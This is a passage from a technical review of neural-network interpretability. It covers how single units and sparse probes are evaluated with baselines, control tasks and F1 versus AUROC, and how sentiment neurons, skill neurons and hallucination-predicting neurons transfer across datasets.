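Antverg and Belinkov also reversed each ranking and added a random one, for a total of seven rankings. They then gave up to 150 of the top units from each ranking to both a linear and a Gaussian classifier.

Accuracy depends on the classifier as well as on the ranking of units. In almost half of the settings, every proper ranking beat the random one, and the random one beat every reversed one, whichever classifier used them. In the others, one classifier did better with a random or even reversed ranking than the other did with its own best units. Sometimes the Gaussian classifier did better, partly because it was better at memorising which words have which label. In other settings it failed because few of the informative units had normally distributed values, and the linear classifier did better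 even with a bad ranking. For small sets of units, the linear classifier was also more accurate with the Gaussian ranking than with its own.

The rankings weren't arbitrary, since with the same classifier, the proper ranking nearly always beat the random one, which in turn beat the reversed one. The mistake is to compare rankings across different classifiers.

A classifier that applies one threshold to one unit can only choose where to put the threshold, so differences in accuracy mostly reflect the units rather than the classifiers. Gurnee and colleagues argue that exact optimisation extends this advantage to somewhat larger sets of units, because it finds the provably best set and so removes ranking errors that could be confused with classifier error. A Gaussian classifier can be an exception even with one unit, because it may use two thresholds if the two classes have different spreads.

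Sajjad and colleagues conclude that researchers should evaluate a ranking with a different method from the one that produced it. Antverg and Belinkov did so by shifting the selected units towards the average of another label, such as from present to past tense, and checking whether the model's predicted word changed only in that attribute. *Probeless* usually trailed in the probing experiments but did best in most of these tests on multilingual BERT. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) also proposes scoring each method by how much its selected units overlap with those of other methods. Overlap is weaker evidence when the methods share an approach. In Antverg and Belinkov's data, *Linear* and *Probeless* usually overlapped the most, and both are designed to find units that separate the classes.

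### Baselines

The majority-class baseline is the accuracy of always giving the most common label. It is 50% on IMDB, but 90% on a dataset where nine texts in ten are negative, so a unit with 88% accuracy on that dataset does worse than always answering "negative".

A bag-of-words classifier uses the words of a text but ignores their order. If such a classifier matches the sentiment neuron, the neuron's accuracy could come from counting words such as "awful". Radford and colleagues list a bag-of-words model with 88.89% accuracy on IMDB, 3.4 points below the neuron. The neuron therefore seems to carry more information about sentiment than that model could get from word counts, although 3.4 points is a modest lead for a network trained on 82 million reviews.

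A probe on all units shows how much a linear classifier can extract from the network. The sentiment neuron's accuracy is impressive partly because a probe on the full state was only slightly more accurate. If that probe had reached 99%, the same unit would look like a minor contributor.

The accuracy of randomly chosen units indicates how much information is available almost anywhere in a network. In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues trained probes on all 9,984 units of BERT, then set all inputs to zero except the top-ranked 20% of units or a random 20%. For part-of-speech tagging, which labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, the top units gave 90.2% accuracy and the random ones 28.5%. For a harder task, tagging each word's syntactic role, the figures were 75.1% and 71.1%. The 75.1% is therefore weak evidence that the top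 units are specialized for syntax, since a random fifth of the network did nearly as well.

Comparison with an untrained network, which has the same architecture but random weights, tests whether training produced the result. This baseline can be surprisingly strong. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) examined ELMo, a recurrent language model. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer tagged parts of speech with 96.6% accuracy, while the same probe on an untrained recurrent network that read ELMo's trained word vectors reached 96.3%. Radford and colleagues report no such test for the sentiment neuron. The closest comparison is Denk's small network, in which no sentiment unit emerged after training on 0.2 million reviews.

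### Control tasks

A probe learns from labels, so its high accuracy may reflect what it learned rather than what the network had already computed. Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks to measure this. For part-of-speech tagging, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, keeping each tag about as common as before. If "ran" was assigned the adjective tag, it had that tag in every context. These labels don't follow grammar, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

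A linear probe on ELMo's first layer scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Because the larger probe can memorise nearly any set of tags, its accuracy on the real ones is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies "selectivity", which is 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one. "Control gap" is a clearer name here, because "selectivity" also describes how narrowly a unit responds to one property.

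Using fewer units widens the control gap. When Durrani and colleagues reduced the 9,984 BERT units to the best 400, accuracy on part-of-speech tagging hardly changed (from 96.0% to 95.9%), but the gap grew from 14.5 to 31.7 points.

A threshold on a single unit can fit very few labellings. If 100 texts are ordered by the unit's activation, a threshold can divide them in only 200 ways, counting both directions. Searching through 4,096 units raises that to 819,200 at most, out of about 10³⁰ ways of labelling the texts. By contrast, a linear probe on all 4,096 units with no penalty on its weights can generally reproduce any labelling of up to 4,097 texts, including a random one. A threshold is far too simple to learn what makes a review favourable, so if it classifies thousands of new reviews correctly, the network must already have computed nearly all of the distinction, apart from any luck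 in the search for the unit.

Random tags for words don't suit a task like IMDB, where each label belongs to a whole review and hardly any review occurs twice. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which probes language models for geographical knowledge, uses a control that suits such tasks. It shuffles the labels among the examples, retrains the probe and averages the results over ten shuffles. For single units, repeating the whole search with shuffled labels and scoring on the same texts directly measures the luck calculated above, without requiring the units to be independent.

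A good control should also leave in place any shortcut the real probe could use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will lead to success when copied into another run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The control probes therefore train on labels shuffled only among states at the same position, and the real probes still score higher. For film reviews, a researcher could shuffle labels only among reviews of similar length.

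*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Its probe, which gets labels from the language model through a learned prompt, scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points less than on real ones. Yet other tests in the paper suggested that this probe learns very little by itself. The objection seems right, because the network's representation contains the identity of each word, which is most of what the control task requires. A small gap between accuracy on real and random labels is therefore a reason to suspect that the probe learned the task itself, but doesn't prove it.

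### When the property is rare

Half of the IMDB reviews are positive, but most properties are much rarer, and then the choice of measure matters. AUROC is the probability that a random positive text has a higher activation than a random negative one. With normal classes of equal variance, the difference between the two activations has a mean of d′σ and a standard deviation of √2·σ, so

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

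Take a unit with the sentiment neuron's d′ of 2.85, and suppose that it detects a property found in only 1% of texts.

| | 50% positive, threshold halfway | 1% positive, threshold halfway | 1% positive, threshold raised for best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.3% | 92.3% | 99.2% |
| Accuracy of the majority class | 50% | 99% | 99% |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

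With the threshold halfway between the means, the unit flags 92 of the 100 positive texts in a sample of 10,000, but it also flags 762 of the 9,900 negative ones, so only 11% of its positive calls are right. Raising the threshold increases precision to 65% but lowers recall to 54%. Accuracy is then 99.2%, only slightly above the 99% from always answering "no". AUROC stays the same because it doesn't depend on the threshold or the proportion of positive texts, which makes it a good measure of separation but a poor guide to how often a positive call will be right.

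Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 measures for scoring a description of a unit. In one test they deleted half of the positive labels at random, which should make the score noticeably worse, and in another they added incorrect ones. F1 and four other measures passed both tests. AUROC failed, and plain accuracy wasn't among the five that passed. AUROC and accuracy barely register missing labels when the property is rare. If a unit perfectly detects a property found in 1% of examples and half the positive labels are deleted, its F1 falls from 1 to 0.67, but its AUROC only falls to 0.9975 and its accuracy to 99.5%.

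F1 has a drawback too, because it depends on how common the property is in the test set. Calling every text positive gives an F1 of 0.20 if 11% of the texts are positive and 0.67 if half are. In the datasets of Gurnee and colleagues, the share of positives is 11% for a programming language and 50% for a person's gender, so an F1 of 0.8 is a much greater achievement for the language. A test set can also contain a far larger share of positives than ordinary text, so a unit that scores well on it may produce mostly false positives on ordinary text.

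## Later searches for single units that solve a task

The sentiment neuron's accuracy on IMDB came within 0.58 percentage points of a probe on the full state. Researchers have since looked for single units, or small sets of them, that do as well on parts of speech, word senses, topics, programming languages and protein structure. One unit suffices for a property if it classifies nearly as well as all units together, and by that standard the results range from near-perfect to failure. Most of the evidence comes from older models. BERT, ELMo and GPT-2 appeared in 2018 and 2019. The largest model that Gurnee and colleagues searched has 6.9 billion parameters, which they estimated was less than a tenth the size of the leading models of 2023.

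### Parts of speech and syntax

Durrani and colleagues measured how few units a probe needs to match one that uses the whole network. They studied ELMo, a transformer version of ELMo, and two other transformers, BERT and XLNet. For each network, they joined the outputs of all layers into one list of units and fitted a linear probe with L1 and L2 penalties. They ranked the units by weight and retrained the probe on the top units, adding about 1% of the network at a time until the probe's accuracy was within half a percentage point of the full probe's.

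Two of their tasks, part-of-speech tagging and semantic tagging, concern single words. Semantic tagging marks a word as a location, an event, an organisation and so on. The other two concern syntax. Chunking marks where phrases begin and continue, and supertagging gives each word a detailed category describing which phrases it combines with.

| Task | Labels | Units needed in BERT (of 9,984) | Accuracy with those units | Accuracy with all units | Units needed in ELMo (of 3,072) |
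|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 44 | 400 | 95.9% | 96.0% | 368 |
| Semantic tagging | 73 | 400 | 92.1% | 92.1% | 307 |
| Chunking | 22 | 1,000 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 983 |
| Supertagging | 1,272 | 1,500 | 92.4% | 92.2% | 1,014 |

In the transformer version of ELMo, supertagging took 2,365 units, a third of the network, possibly because it has far more labels than the other tasks. But the number of labels can't be the whole explanation, because chunking has the fewest labels and still needs two and a half times as many units in BERT as part-of-speech tagging.

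Four hundred units for 44 tags is about nine per tag if no two tags share a unit, but the number varies a lot between tags. Interjections and the word "to" needed few units in every network, while plural proper nouns needed many. Durrani and colleagues suggest that words like "to" are easy because the network can classify them without context.

They don't report how well the best single unit does, and the smallest set they tested in BERT had about 100 units. Their standard is also strict enough that the sentiment neuron would narrowly miss it, since it loses 0.58 points and the limit is half a point.

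Gurnee and colleagues tested one grammatical property at a time, which is a fairer test of a single unit. Some units nearly matched a grammatical category. One neuron in their largest model was active on all the passive verbs, but also on neighbouring prepositions and on some participles that modify nouns. Another responded to most verbs, especially infinitives, but not to passive ones. A unit can therefore score badly on a textbook category while tracking a slightly different category well.

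### Word senses

Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, treated every unit as a possible detector for each of 1,641 concepts, which they defined by dictionary senses of words. They searched ten transformers, the largest being GPT-2 large, with 414,720 units by their count. A unit's score for a sentence was its highest activation on any token. They ranked the sentences by score and calculated the unit's average precision, which is the mean of the precision values at each positive sentence in the ranking. It equals 1 when every positive sentence ranks above every negative one.

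For 1,344 "sense" concepts, the positive sentences contain a word in a particular sense and the negative ones don't contain the word. For the other 297 concepts, called homographs, both sets contain the same word and only its meaning differs. "Chair", for example, can mean a seat or a professor's post.

Suau and colleagues counted a concept as acquired if at least one unit reached an average precision of 0.997, or 0.985 for a homograph. The thresholds are so high because they were chosen to maximize the correlation between the share of acquired concepts and the models' benchmark results. GPT-2 large acquired 202 sense concepts (15%) and 10 homographs (3%). The highest counts in any of the ten models were 240 sense concepts (18%) and 17 homographs (6%). In RoBERTa large, which resembles BERT but was trained differently, almost all sense concepts had a unit with an average precision above 0.90,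 and the median sense concept had seven units above 0.95.

Most of the models did worse on homographs despite their lower threshold, probably because a sense concept only requires detecting a word. A unit that responds to "chair" would pass the sense test whatever the word meant. The distribution over layers supports this explanation. Shallow layers acquired more sense concepts than deep ones, but the first few layers detected hardly any homographs. Telling two meanings apart takes context, which the attention layers must first bring in from other words.

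Some evidence also suggests that the units reflect meaning. In RoBERTa large, the top units for "chair" as a seat overlap most with those for "table" and "bed", while the top units for "chair" as a professorship overlap with those for "fellow" and "director". But this comparison covers the top 1% of units, more than 2,000, so it is weak evidence that the single best unit reflects meaning.

Suau and colleagues scored each unit on the same sentences they used to pick it. Luck still can't explain near-perfect scores, because with at least 200 sentences per concept, the best of 414,720 unrelated units would typically reach only about 67% accuracy. A bigger problem is that their main results include no probe on all units. Without one, when no single unit separates two meanings of a word, we can't tell whether the distinction is spread over several units or absent from the network.

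### Sentiment, topic and inference

In *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) placed 127 learned vectors, called a soft prompt, before each text to get a fixed place at which to read each neuron. They trained these vectors to make RoBERTa base fill a masked position with the right label word, such as "Positive", and kept the network's own weights fixed. RoBERTa's attention runs in both directions, so its activations at the prompt tokens can reflect the text that follows them.

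For each neuron and each prompt token, Wang and colleagues used the neuron's mean activation over the training texts as a threshold. They measured how accurately this threshold classified a separate set of texts, swapping the labels assigned to each side when that improved accuracy. A neuron's score is its accuracy at the best of the 127 prompt tokens, averaged over five separately trained prompts. They call the highest-scoring neurons "skill neurons". They split tasks with three labels into two yes-or-no questions, found the best neuron for each question and combined the two neurons with logistic regression.

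| Task | Prompt-tuned model | Best neuron, tuned prompt | Best neuron, random prompt | Best neuron, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, sentiment of film-review sentences | 91.8% | 91.6% | 78.1% | 52.8% |
| IMDB, sentiment of film reviews | 91.6% | 92.0% | 76.7% | 58.0% |
| QNLI, whether a sentence answers a question | 85.7% | 86.0% | 69.5% | 54.3% |
| AG News, business or sport | 98.8% | 98.9% | 96.0% | 62.7% |
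| DBpedia, company or athlete | 99.7% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 60.9% |
| MNLI, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (two neurons) | 76.8% | 74.7% | 39.8% | 32.2% |
| Tweets, positive, negative or neutral (two neurons) | 70.0% | 56.0% | 48.2% | 48.3% |

In all five two-way tasks, the best neuron came within half a point of the tuned model. The search covered 36,864 neurons at 127 tokens each, or about 4.7 million candidates. By chance alone, the best of these would reach only about 54% accuracy on the 5,000 IMDB reviews used for scoring. The result also depended on reading the neurons at prompt tokens. When Wang and colleagues instead took each neuron's mean or maximum over the input text, they found hardly any highly predictive neurons.

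The 92.0% on IMDB is close to the sentiment neuron's 92.30%, but the two neurons come from very different procedures. The 2017 network was trained without sentiment labels, whereas Wang and colleagues trained their prompts on 20,000 labelled reviews. Prompt tuning makes the network produce an answer at the masked position. A neuron that only carries that answer there would be about as accurate as the tuned model, even if the network works out the sentiment elsewhere.

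The results with random prompts indicate how much the tuning contributes. It adds little for topics, where the best neuron reaches 96.0% and 98.8% without it. Without tuning, the best neuron on IMDB drops from 92.0% to 76.7%, and the two neurons on MNLI drop from 74.7% to 39.8%, not far above the 33.3% expected from guessing. Wang and colleagues conclude that skill neurons most likely arise in pre-training, the original training on unlabelled text. The table supports this conclusion well for topics but only weakly for inference, though they also found that adding noise to the same neurons harms models tuned by other methods.

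The skill neurons clearly fail on the tweets, where two neurons reach 56.0%, 14 points below the tuned model. Wang and colleagues nevertheless describe performance on all seven tasks as comparable to prompt tuning. The untrained network scored 48.3% in every trial, which suggests that its classifier gave every tweet the same label. If so, the skill neurons beat a constant answer by less than eight points.

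### Languages, programming code and facts

Gurnee and colleagues covered the widest range of properties, more than 100 in ten groups. To see how many neurons a probe needs for each property, they started with 256 and reduced the number in steps to one, each time keeping the neurons with the largest weights and refitting the probe. In their comparison of selection methods, exact search reached a mean F1 of 0.83 with one neuron and 0.86 with two, and six more neurons added only 0.04.

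The clearest single neurons respond to the type of text, such as French, patent documents or code in a particular programming language. One neuron in the one-billion-parameter model is active on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such properties are important enough to have dedicated neurons. These properties also apply to nearly every token in a passage, so a neuron that responded both to one of them and to something else could disturb many predictions.

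They also found single neurons for facts about people, including a person's gender, whether the person is alive and which sport an athlete plays. The sport neurons are broader than the probe suggested. They respond to many kinds of words connected with a sport, and the "hockey" neuron looks more like a neuron for Canada.

Two groups of properties had no good single neuron. One was whether a word has a particular prefix or suffix. A probe on many neurons could detect this fairly accurately. Gurnee and colleagues think the network doesn't need a dedicated neuron for it because the vector that represents the token already contains the information.

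Gurnee and colleagues also gave the models true and false statements of fact, expecting to find a neuron that distinguished them. Probes with few neurons did badly, and accuracy kept rising until the probe had about 1,024 neurons, when it reached 90% in the best layer. They suspect that even this probe detected unexpected endings rather than falsehood. The more recent H-neurons are a small set of neurons that instead predict whether a model's own answer will be false.

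### How the size of the model matters

The seven models have between 12,288 and 524,288 feed-forward neurons. As model size increased, fewer neurons sufficed for programming languages and facts about people, but the results for parts of speech and compound words hardly changed. For some of the simplest text properties, such as whether the text contains digits or capitals, the smallest models seemed to need the fewest neurons.

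Gurnee and colleagues explain this mixture by two opposing processes. According to the "quantization" hypothesis, networks learn properties in an order that depends on how much each one reduces the training loss. Parts of speech help with nearly every prediction, so even a small model learns them. Someone's occupation helps only in the rare passages that mention that person, so only a larger model learns it. Larger models therefore have neurons for properties that smaller models don't represent in a single neuron.

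The other process is splitting. A small model may have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one has room for separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. Suppose these three cases are equally common and each has a perfect neuron. The best single neuron for "all capitals" then has no false positives but finds only a third of the examples, so its F1 is 0.5. The small model's one neuron could score 1, even though the larger model represents more about the text.

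A larger model can thus have higher or lower single-unit scores, depending on how broadly the researcher defines the property. Gurnee and colleagues offer the two processes as an interpretation of trends in a single family of models trained on the same data. To test splitting more directly, they propose checking whether the summed activations of a few specific neurons predict the activation of a broader one.

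### Composite properties

Gurnee and colleagues point out that when one neuron classifies a property badly but five together classify it well, the property may be a composite of simpler ones, each with its own neuron, rather than a single property spread over many neurons.

Their examples include athletes. Suppose a dataset has five equally common kinds of athlete and the network has a perfect neuron for each. The best single neuron detects one athlete in five, for an F1 of 0.33, while a probe on all five neurons is perfect. "Living female footballer" is composite in another way, because all three parts must hold at once. If half the people in a dataset are alive, half are female and a fifth are footballers, and these facts are independent, the footballer neuron detects every living female footballer, but they make up only a quarter of the people it detects. Its F1 is 0.40, and a probe on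 the three relevant neurons is again perfect.

Accuracy rises similarly when a property is spread across several units. For example, if eight independent units each have a separation d′ of 1, each is 69% accurate alone. Together they have a d′ of √8 ≈ 2.83 and are 92% accurate, about the same as the sentiment neuron.

To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to look at which neurons are active together. For each athlete, only the neuron for that person's sport should be active, whereas scattered units should all shift a little on every positive example. This check doesn't work for living female footballers, because all three neurons are active together, as scattered units would be. In that case it helps to test each neuron on simpler properties, such as being alive.

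The same doubt applies to Durrani and colleagues' results on syntax. A supertag is built from simpler categories. For example, the tag of a transitive verb indicates that the verb combines with a noun phrase on each side. Supertagging may therefore need 1,500 units in BERT because the labels are complex rather than because BERT spreads each piece of syntactic information widely.

### Proteins and emotions

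The closest relative of the 2017 network outside language is UniRep, a multiplicative LSTM like the one behind the sentiment neuron, which Alley and colleagues introduced in 2019. *Speaking to nature* (Bojar, 2019) describes it as a language model for proteins with amino acids as its characters. UniRep was trained to predict the next amino acid in 24 million amino acid sequences, and it represents a protein as 1,900 numbers, according to *Deep learning allows genome-scale prediction of Michaelis constants from structural features*, which uses it to represent enzymes.

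Alley and colleagues reported a single unit that distinguishes helices from sheets, the two most common regular shapes that parts of a protein chain fold into. Knowing the shape helps to predict the next amino acid, much as knowing a reviewer's opinion helps to predict the text of a review. Amino acids that face the protein's interior tend to repel water, and they often recur every three or four positions in a helix but every second position in a strand of a sheet. The result shows that such a unit can also form in a network trained on a very different kind of data. But because this network is also a multiplicative LSTM, the result can't show whether that architecture favours single units. The contrast between helix and sheet is also a simplification, since many parts of a protein are neither.

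In 2025 and 2026, researchers looked for emotion neurons in text and audio models. Emotion is a harder target than sentiment because it has many categories instead of two. If a network had separate neurons for anger, joy and fear, none of them alone could separate all emotional passages from neutral ones. It is therefore better to search for one emotion at a time and to include other emotions among the negative examples. Otherwise, a neuron that responds to any strong feeling could be mistaken for an anger neuron. In audio, so could a neuron that responds to loudness, since angry speech is often loud.

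### Which properties have a unit, and which searches go unreported

Single units do best on broad distinctions that hold throughout a passage and affect many predictions, such as its language or topic, or whether a review is favourable. They do worse on fine distinctions, such as between two meanings of one word, and on labels that combine several simpler properties. Both patterns have exceptions. Two neurons nearly matched a tuned model on MNLI, which requires comparing two sentences, but fell well short on the sentiment of tweets.

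How often one unit suffices depends heavily on the average precision required. RoBERTa large has a suitable unit for 15% of the sense concepts at a threshold of 0.997, and for almost all of them at 0.90. It also depends on which properties are tested. DBpedia has 14 topics and AG News has four, but Wang and colleagues used only two from each. Their near-perfect scores show that one neuron can distinguish two topics, such as companies and athletes, but not that it can sort articles among all the topics.

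The published record probably makes single units that solve a task look more common than they are. A researcher who finds a good unit can name and illustrate it, but a search that finds nothing is harder to publish, and no one has counted the failures. Unusually, Gurnee and colleagues list theirs, though in an appendix. Studies that fix a long list of properties in advance and report every result, as Suau and colleagues did, give a better idea of the success rate than a collection of striking examples. In other cases, such as subjectivity in the 2017 paper, readers can't tell whether a search failed or never took place.

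## Transfer to other datasets and domains

Researchers use "transfer" for at least three different results about a unit's accuracy, which support different conclusions about what the unit does.

### Three kinds of transfer

*Task transfer* means using what a network learned from its training objective to perform a labelled task. The 2017 network was trained only to predict the next byte, yet one of its units sorts reviews by sentiment.

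In *fixed-threshold transfer*, the researcher chooses a unit, a direction and a threshold on one labelled dataset and applies all three unchanged to a second labelled dataset. For a probe on several units, the researcher keeps the weights and the constant fixed.

*Refitted transfer* keeps only the unit. The researcher fits a new threshold on each dataset, and usually a new direction as well.

Task transfer shows that learning to predict text was enough to produce a unit that separates the classes, but not how widely that unit works. Transfer with a fixed threshold is the best evidence of what the unit does, because a given value has to indicate the same thing in both datasets. Transfer with a refitted threshold is weaker evidence, since the same value could indicate praise in one dataset and complaint in the other. If the direction is refitted too, the unit can score well on both datasets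 even if its relation to sentiment is completely reversed between them.

Suppose a unit has a separation d′ of 2.85 and an accuracy of 92.3%, like the sentiment neuron on IMDB. On a second dataset, the separation is the same, but all the unit's values are one standard deviation higher. The old threshold gives 83% accuracy there, while a refitted one gives 92.3%. If the values rise by the full distance between the class means, the old threshold gives only 54%. AUROC is 0.98 in every case because it depends only on how the unit ranks the texts. Measuring AUROC with the direction kept from the first dataset is therefore more lenient than fixed-threshold transfer, but it still detects a reversal, which pushes AUROC below 0.5.

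### The sentiment neuron on four datasets

The 92.30% accuracy that Radford and colleagues reported on IMDB is an example of task transfer. Donnelly and Roegiest tested refitted transfer by training a new classifier for each of four datasets, with the sentiment neuron as its only input.

| Dataset | Sentiment neuron alone | All 4,096 units | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, film-review sentences | 88.52% | 91.76% | 3.24 |
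| MR, film-review sentences | 84.52% | 87.52% | 3.00 |
| CR, product-review sentences | 88.33% | 91.38% | 3.05 |
| IMDB, whole film reviews | 91.46% | 92.28% | 0.82 |

The unit works on all four datasets, but it comes within a point of the full state only on IMDB. On single sentences the gap is about three points. A long review usually repeats its opinion, which may make up for the unit's mistakes on individual sentences. The 2017 claim that a single number holds almost all of the network's sentiment information therefore depends on the dataset where the unit comes closest to the full state. All four datasets also contain English reviews of films or products, and neither paper reports how a threshold fitted on one dataset performs on another.

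### Adding one word to the end

Donnelly and Roegiest also added a positive word ("Wonderful") or a negative one ("Terrible") to the end of every test text, keeping the original labels and leaving the classifier unchanged. They tested two probes this way, one on the final state, as Radford and colleagues had used, and one on the average of the states over the whole text.

| Test texts | Final state, unaltered | Positive word added | Negative word added | Average state, unaltered | Positive word added | Negative word added |
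|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 91.76% | 52.17% | 72.16% | 88.03% | 89.13% | 89.02% |
| MR | 87.52% | 57.22% | 59.52% | 82.97% | 82.88% | 83.63% |
| CR | 91.38% | 77.06% | 48.01% | 89.52% | 90.05% | 90.98% |
| IMDB, one word | 92.28% | 91.16% | 90.69% | 92.82% | 92.87% | 92.91% |
| IMDB, ten words | 92.28% | 50.30% | 53.17% | 92.82% | 89.73% | 92.68% |

About half of the SST sentences are positive, so 52.17% is roughly what a classifier would score by labelling every sentence positive. The last word can flip the sign of a unit's final value. Averaging the unit's value over the whole text removes this weakness because one word makes up only a small part of it. For example, if a unit stays at −0.5 for the 100 bytes of a negative sentence and jumps to 1 for the ten bytes of " Wonderful", its final value is 1, but its average is still negative, at −0.36.

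Averaging provides this protection, but on short texts the averaged state starts out two to five points less accurate than the final state. A probe trained on the averaged state also gives large weights to more units, so the sentiment neuron's dominance in the 2017 probe depends partly on reading the final state.

Adding a single word lowered accuracy only slightly on IMDB. Because IMDB reviews are about ten times as long as the other texts, Donnelly and Roegiest then added ten words, and accuracy fell to about 50%. This suggests that the final state doesn't simply reflect the last word, since one word would then have been enough for a long review too. The result fits better with a cell that accumulates evidence, because it would take more than one "Wonderful" to outweigh many sentences of complaint.

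These figures describe a probe on all 4,096 units. The sentiment neuron dominates the SST probe and reacts sharply to emotive words, so it very likely contributed to the errors. But the other 4,095 units may have caused many of them, so the neuron alone wouldn't necessarily fall to 52%. Donnelly and Roegiest don't report testing the single-unit classifier on the altered texts. They also don't report adding a neutral word such as "Wednesday", which would show how much of the drop comes from sentiment and how much from an odd ending.

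Two accounts of the unit's function also lead to different predictions for this test. If the unit estimates the reviewer's overall verdict, one stray word shouldn't reverse it. But if it estimates local sentiment, as Radford and colleagues proposed, it should turn positive after "Wonderful". A classifier that uses the unit's final value as the verdict will then be wrong, even though the unit is working as described.

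### H-neurons and questions about facts

A "hallucination" is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for feed-forward neurons whose activity predicts hallucinations in *H-Neurons*, and tested them with fixed-threshold transfer. They used small sets of these neurons, so the results apply to sparse probes rather than single-neuron classifiers.

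They began with TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, and sampled ten answers to each question from the model. They kept 1,000 questions that the model got right all ten times and 1,000 that it got wrong all ten times, which removes most lucky guesses and slips. GPT-4o then marked the words in each response that gave the answer. For each neuron, the researchers calculated

contribution = size of the neuron's own output ÷ size of the whole layer's output

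and averaged it over the answer words, and separately over the rest of the response. An L1 probe learned to distinguish the answer words of false responses from everything else, including the answer words of true responses. The H-neurons are the ones with positive weights. In Llama-3.1-8B they make up 0.02 in every thousand neurons, or about nine in all.

Gao and colleagues applied the probe unchanged to balanced sets of single responses from four collections of questions. NQ-Open also covers general knowledge, BioASQ covers biomedicine, and NonExist contains questions about invented things, such as who manufactures a medicine that doesn't exist. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among six models and, for comparison, the same figures for probes on an equal number of random neurons.

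| Questions | H-neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 70.1–83.6% | 56.1–68.4% |
| NQ-Open | 63.3–71.5% | 53.0–59.7% |
| BioASQ | 66.0–75.5% | 52.8–66.9% |
| NonExist | 43.1–96.7% | 50.6–80.9% |

On the three new collections, the H-neurons were more accurate than the random neurons in 17 of 18 comparisons. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on NonExist, where the H-neurons reached 43.1% and the random neurons 50.6%. The H-neurons were also less accurate than on TriviaQA, by 6 to 16 points on NQ-Open and 3 to 12 points on BioASQ.

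The high scores on NonExist are harder to interpret. Any confident answer to a NonExist question is a hallucination, so the truthful responses must be those in which the model declines to answer. A probe could therefore separate truthful responses from hallucinations just by detecting whether the model gave an answer. In Mistral-7B, even random neurons reached 80.9%, far above their results on the other questions, which suggests that the two groups of responses differ in an easily detected way.

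Gao and colleagues also applied the probes to each model's base version, from before it was trained to follow instructions. They used AUROC because this training shifts activations and makes the old threshold unreliable. All six probes scored above chance on all three datasets. The neurons' relation to false answers therefore seems to date from pre-training, though this comparison doesn't test whether the threshold carries over.

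### Six domains

*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reports a much less favourable result. Vaddi and Vaddi trained L1 probes on each of six domains in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, then tested every probe on every domain. Mean AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. If the probe's scores follow normal distributions with equal variance, these correspond to accuracies of about 71% and 54%. Across the five models, the gap in AUROC ranged from 0.160 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.294 in Phi-3.5-mini.

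Probes trained on TriviaQA, which Gao and colleagues also used, had a mean AUROC of 0.861 on TriviaQA but 0.589 on the other five domains, where they mostly lost the ability to rank wrong answers above right ones. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so a shift in the neurons' overall activity can't explain the drop.

| Domain | Task | Form of the answer | Mean AUROC within the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
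| General (TriviaQA) | answer a factual question | free text | 0.861 |
| Legal (CaseHOLD) | identify the holding of a case | one of five choices | 0.796 |
| Financial (FinancialPhraseBank) | classify the sentiment of a sentence | one of three classes | 0.811 |
| Science (ARC-Challenge) | answer a school science question | one of four choices | 0.802 |
| Moral (ETHICS) | judge an action | one of two classes | 0.846 |
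| Code (Devign) | detect a security flaw | one of two classes | 0.585 |

Some probes did transfer to other domains. Legal probes had a mean AUROC of 0.698 on science questions, and science probes had a mean of 0.722 on legal questions. Others did worse than chance, such as the code probe in Nemotron-4B, which had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral questions. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that each domain has its own hallucination neurons, and that neurons which predict errors in one domain can predict correct answers in another.

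### Why the two studies disagree

All four collections used by Gao and colleagues contain questions that call for a short factual answer, but in the six-domain study only TriviaQA does. A model that misjudges the sentiment of a financial sentence has made an error, but it hasn't invented a fact. Since the subject, the task and the form of the answer all change at once, the study can't show that the change of subject caused the failure. BioASQ is a better test of a change of subject because its questions are biomedical but still call for facts, and H-neurons kept much of their accuracy there.

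The answer format could also explain which probes transferred. Legal and science questions are the only two multiple-choice domains. If a model tends to choose the same letter in both, its errors would cluster on that letter and produce a similar result. Vaddi and Vaddi instead suggest that both domains require structured reasoning.

A probe for hallucination may have learned only which answer the model gave. Suppose the correct answer to 30 of 100 questions is "yes", and a model answers "yes" to those 30 and to 40 others. All 40 of its errors are "yes" answers, so a probe that detects only the word "yes" has an AUROC of 0.75 for errors. In a second domain, the same model answers "no" too often by the same amount, so the probe's AUROC is 0.25. The probe appears to detect errors in one domain and correct answers in the other, though it has learned nothing about hallucination.

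The result for Nemotron-4B fits this explanation better than it fits a code-specific error signal. The code probe barely worked on code, with an AUROC of 0.563. Its AUROC on moral questions was 0.210, which would become 0.790 if its output were reversed, so it carries far more information about moral errors than about the code errors it was trained to detect. Both tasks have two possible answers. Across the five models, the AUROC of the code probe on moral questions ranges from 0.210 to 0.662, as it might if each model had its own preferred answer. A baseline that uses only the model's answer would test this explanation directly, unlike Vaddi and Vaddi's resampling, label permutations and repeated fits.

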